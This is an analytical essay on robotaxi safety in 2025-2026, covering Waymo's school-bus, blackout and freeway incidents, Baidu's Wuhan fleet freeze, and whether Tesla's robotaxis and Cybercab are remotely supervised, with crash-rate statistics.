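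School buses are the hardest case for Templeton. *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars began illegally passing stopped buses in Atlanta at the start of the school year in September 2025. The company announced a fix in November and filed a recall on 10 December, but its cars were still passing stopped buses on 12 January. A low overall crash rate doesn't excuse this, because it averages in the many situations the cars handle well. The relevant measure is how often a car that meets a stopped school bus drives past it, compared with human drivers, who also pass them illegally.

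### The blackout and the people who answer the cars

Koopman also thinks larger fleets fail in new ways. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, while every car in a fleet runs the same software and depends on the same support staff. A hundred cars that each stall once a year are a minor nuisance if they stall on different days, but they can block a city if they all stall in the same minute, even though the number of stalls per mile is the same.

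Waymo had such a failure on Saturday, 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. (Templeton dates it to the 21st.) Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals. The company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but admitted that a spike in requests created a backlog and that the delays added to the congestion.

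In a February 2026 column, Templeton attributed this to Waymo having too few assistants on call. Waymo typically has 70 on duty for a fleet of nearly 3,000 cars, and he estimated that 2,000 of those cars are in service at peak times. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can give 140 answers a minute, which is plenty on an ordinary day. But if 700 cars request help at once, the last one waits five minutes, probably in the middle of an intersection.

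Waymo told Reuters that it had set up these confirmation checks during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. The checks made sense for a few cars but helped to block city streets once there were hundreds. Roy reports in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* that Koopman and Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Koopman said. Their proposal seems reasonable, because a company can rehearse or simulate a power cut and show a regulator how long its cars would wait for an answer.

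Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo said little in public about the stalled cars at a CPUC conference on 9 January. An essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society had already argued that Waymo should be much more open about the blackout and other incidents, including one in which a car failed to detect a stowaway in its trunk. Templeton had written in his year-end review that if a company won't disclose its safety data, the data are probably not great. He was thinking of companies that hide their crash rates, which Waymo doesn't, but the same reasoning suggests that the number of stalled cars was embarrassing.

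Templeton's February column, *Waymo Overseas Human Assist Wasn't Secret, But Is It Secure?*, mainly responded to news stories that followed Senate testimony by Waymo and Tesla. Many stories expressed shock that people help Waymo's cars and that many of those people work outside the United States. Templeton replied that every known self-driving team uses remote assistants. He compared their job to sitting in the back of a taxi with a fairly stupid driver, who knows how to drive without crashing but may ask which way to go around some construction. Usually the car sends a short menu of options and the assistant picks one. Waymo says the car can refuse an instruction it assesses as unsafe. The exception is a system for moving stuck cars off the road, which only staff in the United States may operate and which the company said it had never used.

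In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman says that all robotaxis have remote drivers. He suggests that a Waymo waiting for help may drop for tens of seconds from Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, where a car drives itself within set limits, to Level 2, where a person must supervise it. Templeton's taxi comparison fits the menus better than Koopman's description does. But Templeton acknowledges that assistants can also tell a car to ignore an obstacle or go through what looks like a red light. His comparison fits those cases less well, because the assistant's judgement may be all that prevents a crash.

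The label matters little for most purposes. Koopman himself says the real question is whether the car and its assistants are acceptably safe together, and Waymo's crash rates already include any crashes that the assistants' mistakes cause.

Templeton was more concerned about intruders. He assumed that somebody would eventually break into a remote assistant's console, but thought the threat was small because an intruder could only move a car very slowly. He overlooks an easier attack, which is to keep the cars stopped by delaying the remote assistants' answers. Anyone who could do this to several hundred cars could recreate the blackout's traffic jams whenever they chose.

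Templeton suggested that Waymo submit its security to outside audits. He thought outside certification of training could make sense if companies trained badly or didn't offer enough evidence that they trained well, but he suspected that no active company needed it yet. That is a high bar for a regulator to meet, and two months earlier Waymo had already had too few assistants during a citywide emergency.

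### A fleet stops in Wuhan

Baidu had a worse failure on 31 March 2026. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that more than a hundred of its Apollo Go robotaxis froze on the streets of Wuhan, some on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. The police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., reported no injuries and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). Injury statistics would therefore not reflect the failure.

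China's government responded by suspending new licenses for Level 4 vehicles nationwide. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) adds that local governments had to tighten their safety reviews and that companies could not expand or start new test projects. The suspension also affected Pony.ai and WeRide, whose cars had not stalled. Bamboo Works, a news site that covers Chinese companies, wrote that the suspension might set the country's robotaxis back by a year or more but help in the long run by building public trust.

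Pausing every fleet makes sense if the authorities suspect that others share the weakness, as any fleet that depends on a central system might. It is harder to justify once they know the cause, because it then holds back careful companies for a competitor's fault. Templeton has also long stressed that delay leads to more deaths. Years before the column, when California's DMV first proposed rules that kept unmanned cars off the road, he wrote that "the strategy of taking no risk is the wrong one".

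### Waymo loses the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. Templeton welcomed this in his review, because avoiding freeways had made some trips far too slow. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar it from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo's trouble was mostly with construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 and in June filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of cars driving into closed work zones. It resumed freeway rides later in the year. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, where workers were present. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding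 back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated". That description is hard to accept after more than a dozen earlier cases. The company also paused its freeway service in other states, which California's order didn't require. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo's cars still carry passengers on surface streets, and the company planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

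Templeton titled his column on the order *California DMV Pulls Waymo From Freeways. When Should They Do That?* The summary on his blog, written by a language model, gives the facts of the order but not his answer. His earlier writing could support or oppose the order. He thinks statistics should count for more than incidents, and nobody was hurt. But in 2023 he limited his tolerance to small, early fleets, and Waymo, with about 3,000 cars, is past that stage.

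The case for the order is stronger than the absence of injuries suggests, because road workers on foot depend on drivers staying out of closed lanes, and the DMV couldn't get a reliable injury rate until workers had been injured. Waymo's published crash rates can't settle the matter, since they use benchmarks for surface streets. A better measure would compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter the closed work zones they come to.

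The order's timing was also sensible. Waymo had found the problem, withdrawn, issued a recall and returned, and the DMV barred it from freeways only after the problem recurred. The restriction covers one company and one kind of road, so it is much narrower than the suspension of Cruise or the pause in China. Its drawback is that some passengers will take slower routes and others will go by freeway with a human driver. The order's main weakness is that the DMV gave no timetable for reviewing Waymo's fixes.

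In December 2025, Templeton forecast that Waymo would add a number of new cities and make a series of embarrassing mistakes. He was right about both, but neither prediction was bold. Waymo had already announced several of the cities, and by November 2026 it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas by Potter's count, or 13 by Aguilar Prieto's. Templeton also hoped that Waymo would learn not to repeat its mistakes, but its cars repeated mistakes involving both school buses and work zones after the company had announced fixes.

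## Is Tesla's robotaxi unsupervised? The argument of 2025 and 2026

Before Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, Elon Musk promised that the cars would drive unsupervised with nobody inside. He expected to start with about 10 cars and "probably" reach 1,000 within a few months, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Is Hiring Humans To Control Its 'Self-Driving' Robotaxis*. The service opened with an employee in every car, and six months later Templeton counted only about 20 cars in Austin.

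On an earnings call in October, Tesla set a new deadline of the end of the year for removing the safety drivers in at least parts of Austin. Templeton (2025), in *Tesla Earnings Call Offers Self Driving Updates, Similar Predictions*, called this Tesla's boldest prediction because the date was little more than two months away. He noted that Musk had been calling unsupervised FSD imminent for over eight years and had never met a deadline. Musk also said the safety drivers would stay until Tesla believed it was safe to remove them, so the date was more a hope than a commitment.

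### Three crashes in 200,000 miles

In the same column, Templeton counted three at-fault Tesla crashes in about 200,000 miles of driving in Austin, or one every 67,000 miles. He put Waymo's comparable figure for the previous year at one every 2.3 million miles, which makes Tesla's rate about 34 times as high.

Three crashes is a very small count, and the usual 95% interval is about 0.6 to 8.8. Tesla's true rate could therefore have been anywhere from one crash per 320,000 miles to one per 23,000, or between 7 and 100 times Waymo's rate. Luck is still a poor explanation for the whole gap, because a fleet as good as Waymo's would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of three or more at-fault crashes in 200,000 miles.

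It is less certain who was at fault. Tesla had redacted the narratives in its crash reports, so Templeton had little information about the crashes. He corrected the column after including one that was neither new nor Tesla's fault. Tesla released the narratives in May 2026. In one July 2025 crash, a robotaxi would not move forward and the employee on board asked for help. A remote operator took control, drove the car up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026). The employee reported minor injuries, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*.

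This may be the injury crash that Templeton counted. If so, a person caused it, and the software's total falls to two crashes. A fleet with Waymo's record would still have only a 1 in 280 chance of having two or more.

Tesla's cars also had safety drivers, while Waymo's had nobody on board to prevent a crash. If Tesla's employees caught nine of every ten mistakes that would have ended in a crash, the software alone would have crashed about once every 6,700 miles. Templeton called three crashes a poor number for an unsupervised system and "off-the-charts poor" for a supervised one. Tesla was in its first months of service, though, and Waymo had been operating for years. The comparison is good evidence that Tesla was far behind in 2025, but not that it would stay behind.

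Jeremy Cooke, a reader who described himself as a substantial Tesla shareholder, disputed the crashes. He wrote that there had been only two tiny contacts, with no damage, and asked for evidence of an injury. He thought Tesla was being extremely careful because the press was waiting for it to fail, and he accused Forbes of constantly trying to devalue Musk and Tesla.

Templeton replied that the crashes were in Tesla's own reports to NHTSA, and that the Tesla was towed away after the injury crash. He added that no other company redacted its reports so heavily, and asked why Tesla would hide information if it were good. Templeton had the stronger case that the crashes happened, but Cooke had a point about their severity, since Templeton himself said that the other two were at low speed and only "probably" did some damage.

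The full set of reports supports both men to some extent. In February 2026, *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate for human drivers. That count included every crash, whoever caused it. When Tesla released the narratives for all 17 crashes up to March, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that most were not the software's fault. The average speed was 5.9 mph, and in several cases another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla, according to the industry site EVwire.

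### Five ways to watch a car

In December 2025, people in Austin began to see Tesla robotaxis driving with nobody in them, and Ashok Elluswamy, who leads FSD at Tesla, confirmed the sightings. Templeton warned in *Tesla Deploys Robotaxis With Nobody In Them. Are They Unsupervised?* that an empty car does little to prove that nobody is supervising it. Vay, a German company, already uses remote drivers to deliver empty cars to customers in Las Vegas.

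He ranked the possible arrangements by comparing the car to a teenager learning to drive:

1. **Standard safety driver.** The instructor has a full set of controls, watches carefully and takes over when needed.
2. **Safety driver in the right seat.** The instructor has a brake and can grab the wheel.
3. **Remote supervisor.** The instructor is elsewhere and has sluggish controls, so the student must be able to brake and pull over when told.
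4. **Remote monitor.** The instructor watches carefully but can only press the brake, perhaps late. The student must handle the basics alone.
5. **Remote advice.** The instructor sits in the back seat reading, and the student asks for help when confused.

Full-time supervision ends only with remote advice. Templeton called ending it the biggest and hardest step in making a robocar, one that "dwarfs all the rest". Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and the person watching it catches 99 out of 100. One mistake per million miles then goes uncaught. Without the watcher, the software would have to make a hundredth as many dangerous mistakes to keep that record. Moving the watcher out of the car first makes the change less abrupt, because the car has to cope with more on its own while somebody can still stop it.

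Templeton strongly suspected that Tesla was watching its empty cars. He cited a June photograph of Tesla's control room, showing consoles with steering wheels, and job advertisements for developers of remote driving systems. These are good evidence that Tesla could drive cars remotely, or soon would be able to, but they do not establish that anybody was watching the empty cars in December.

He inferred that from what other companies had done. He knew Cruise and a few others had watched their first empty cars, and he expected Waymo had too, since it would be foolish not to. The fence crash later confirmed that Tesla was using remote drivers as early as July 2025. Better evidence that Tesla was watching its cars full time came in January.

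### From chase cars to the Cybercab

On 22 January 2026, Musk announced rides in Austin with "no safety monitor in the car", as Transport Topics (2026) reports. He had missed his deadline by three weeks. A rider's video showed other cars following the robotaxis, with Tesla employees in them, according to The Drive (2026). People in a chase car are watching full time, so these rides did not count as unsupervised under Templeton's definition.

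Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reports that an independent tracker never found more than eight Tesla robotaxis running without a safety driver, and that at least four of those then went unseen for a month.

Tesla gave its best reply in a letter of 26 March 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating how self-driving companies use remote staff. The letter describes remote advice, with an extra power to move a stuck car (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). According to the letter, Tesla's remote operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it. They can take direct control only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph.

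Some of this fits the crash reports. The remote operator who hit the fence was driving the car at 8 mph, and another drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026. In both cases the employee on board had asked for help first.

But the letter covers only "remote assistance operators". Tesla could have other employees watching the cars under another title, as the people in the chase cars had been, and nothing in the letter excludes somebody with a remote stop button. Tesla also told the senator that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, although every car had an employee on board for the first seven months. If Tesla uses the term that loosely, it is hard to know what the rest of the letter rules out.

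Tesla uses different language in California. DSHR's Blog (2026), which is critical of the company, quotes an account of a filing in which Tesla argued that its cars there were not autonomous vehicles under state law. In the same proceeding, Tesla opposed a Waymo proposal to stop companies from calling such services "driverless" or "robotaxi". Tesla can make different claims about different services without contradicting itself, but passengers may find it hard to tell which kind of service they are using.

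In the summer of 2026, tracking indicated that Tesla had removed the safety drivers from its Austin fleet. The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* describes a car that crept towards plastic posts, reversed, crept forward again and drove through them. An attentive remote monitor should have stopped it. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the car was unwatched, the signal lagged or a remote operator told it to go ahead.

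On 3 September, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Passengers have no way to take control in an emergency (Fortune, 2026). NHTSA said the next day that it was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*). The design rules out an instructor who can grab the wheel, but a person could still be watching remotely.

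Templeton argued in a column later that year that the Cybercab was probably still supervised. In the notice on his blog, he says the column gives many reasons, and he repeats his main reason from December, which is the practice of other companies.

This argument is strong for the first weeks of a new vehicle, particularly when the company had used chase cars to follow its previous one. It gets weaker as the fleet grows. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, and estimated that there were 1,000 of them (NHTSA, 2026). Musk had forecast 1,000 cars in a few months, but reaching that number took well over a year.

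Tesla's letter describes shifts with 7.5 hours of active time. If all 1,000 cars ran for 16 hours a day with one watcher each, the company would need more than 2,100 watchers a day. Tesla could afford that for a while, but it would defeat the purpose of the business. The number of cars on the road at once is probably much lower, so full-time supervision would be expensive but not impossible.

The safety record doesn't resolve the question either. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* gives the fleet's unsupervised mileage in September as one million miles. A company with Waymo's at-fault rate would expect fewer than one at-fault crash over that distance. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months or so. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate from that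 without knowing how many miles they drove and who was at fault.

### Twenty-five times better than what?

Tesla has released more data about the supervised FSD in its customers' cars. Templeton, who gave the software a failing grade in 2022, conceded in his review of 2025 that after years of "highly misleading" numbers on Autopilot, Tesla had published "more usable" ones on FSD. He thought the FSD numbers suggested that, on city streets, driving with supervised FSD was no more dangerous than driving without it.

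The size of any safety advantage depends heavily on the comparison. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *特斯拉预告FSD v15安全升级 反应更快、避险更早* (2026), reports Tesla's figures for crashes serious enough to set off an airbag. Cars using supervised FSD have one every 5.1 to 5.7 million miles, against one every 699,000 miles for American cars in general, which Tesla describes as about seven times better. But manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking have one every 2.1 million miles, and compared with them the advantage is only 2.4 to 2.7 times.

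The comparison with other Teslas is fairer than one with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features. But it still measures the software together with a human supervisor, so it can't show how safely the software would drive alone.

The trend is also in dispute. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates that crashes with FSD engaged rose faster than miles in 2026. But city driving grew from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in Tesla's reports over about a year, which would raise the crash rate somewhat even if the software had not changed.

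In November 2026, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 and said that a new vision encoder, the part of the software that interprets camera images, improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. The robotaxis use the same encoder. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla did not give the starting figure or the conditions.

The ratio can't be used to judge how safe the car is without a starting figure. If version 14 needed a critical intervention every 400 miles, version 15 would need one every 10,000. If version 14 needed one every 20,000 miles, version 15 would need one every 500,000. Templeton considers 200 miles a day reasonable for a city taxi, so a fleet of 1,000 would cover 200,000 miles a day. At one critical intervention per 10,000 miles, the fleet would need 20 a day, with nobody there to make them. At one per 500,000 miles, it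 would need one every two and a half days.

The lower baseline is not absurd. In July 2025, a crowd-sourced tracker put an earlier version of FSD at about one critical disengagement per 340 miles (Fortune, 2025). *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) relays Electrek's estimate of about 50,000 miles for version 15. That estimate implies about 2,000 miles for version 14 and would leave the same fleet with four critical interventions a day.

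Templeton also argued in his column on the release that progress slows as a system approaches superhuman safety, so a 25-fold jump suggests that version 14 was much worse than its enthusiastic reviewers believed. This account of the column comes from a summary on his blog written by a language model.

This is plausible, though a large ratio could also come from testing the software on selected difficult scenes. The reviewers could be honest and still be wrong about safety. An owner who drives 1,000 miles a month in a car that needs a critical intervention every 2,000 miles would have a frightening moment only once every two months, and would probably love the car.

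### What Tesla's secrecy shows

Templeton's rule is that undisclosed safety data are probably "not great". He also predicted that a company hiding its data would not put an autonomous robotaxi into production any time soon. Tesla then launched the Cybercab without publishing its data, so either the prediction failed or the Cybercab is supervised. Templeton has argued that it probably is supervised. He may be right, but he should be wary of a definition of supervision that also saves his prediction.

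Secrecy is weaker evidence of poor data when companies with good data are often secretive too. Suppose half of all companies have poor data, and 90% of those hide it, compared with 30% of companies with good data. A company that hides its data then has a 75% chance of having poor data. If 90% of companies with good data also hid it, that chance would be 50%, the same as for any other company.

Senator Edward J. Markey's investigation found a case of the second kind. All seven companies he asked refused to say how often their remote staff step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They included Waymo, which publishes a strong crash record. Tesla told the senator that fuller answers to some of his questions would reveal trade secrets, and the self-driving company Nuro said that details could create security vulnerabilities. Companies may also fear that journalists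 will count every harmless request for help as a failure.

The crash narratives were a better test of the rule, because Tesla was the only operator that redacted all of them. It had told NHTSA that they were confidential business information, but other companies with similar secrets had not redacted theirs in full. When the narratives came out, they reflected better on Tesla's software than its critics might have expected, but worse on its remote operators, who had caused two of the crashes. Electrek has since reported a third crash under remote control, in Houston. Tesla did have something embarrassing to hide, as the rule predicted, but the rule was little help in identifying what it was.

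Tesla also publishes detailed statistics when it has a reason to. *Article 39*, its page of evidence about supervised FSD in Europe, defines its comparison groups and statistical methods and reports more than 230,000 scenario tests in six cities. Tesla could publish similar detail about its robotaxis, and its choice not to is some evidence that the numbers would not help it.

Knowing how many remote operators Tesla has on duty would largely settle whether anyone watches its robotaxis full time. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, so they can't be watching each car. When Senator Markey asked Tesla how many remote operators it had at each location, Tesla named the locations, Austin and Palo Alto, but gave no numbers.
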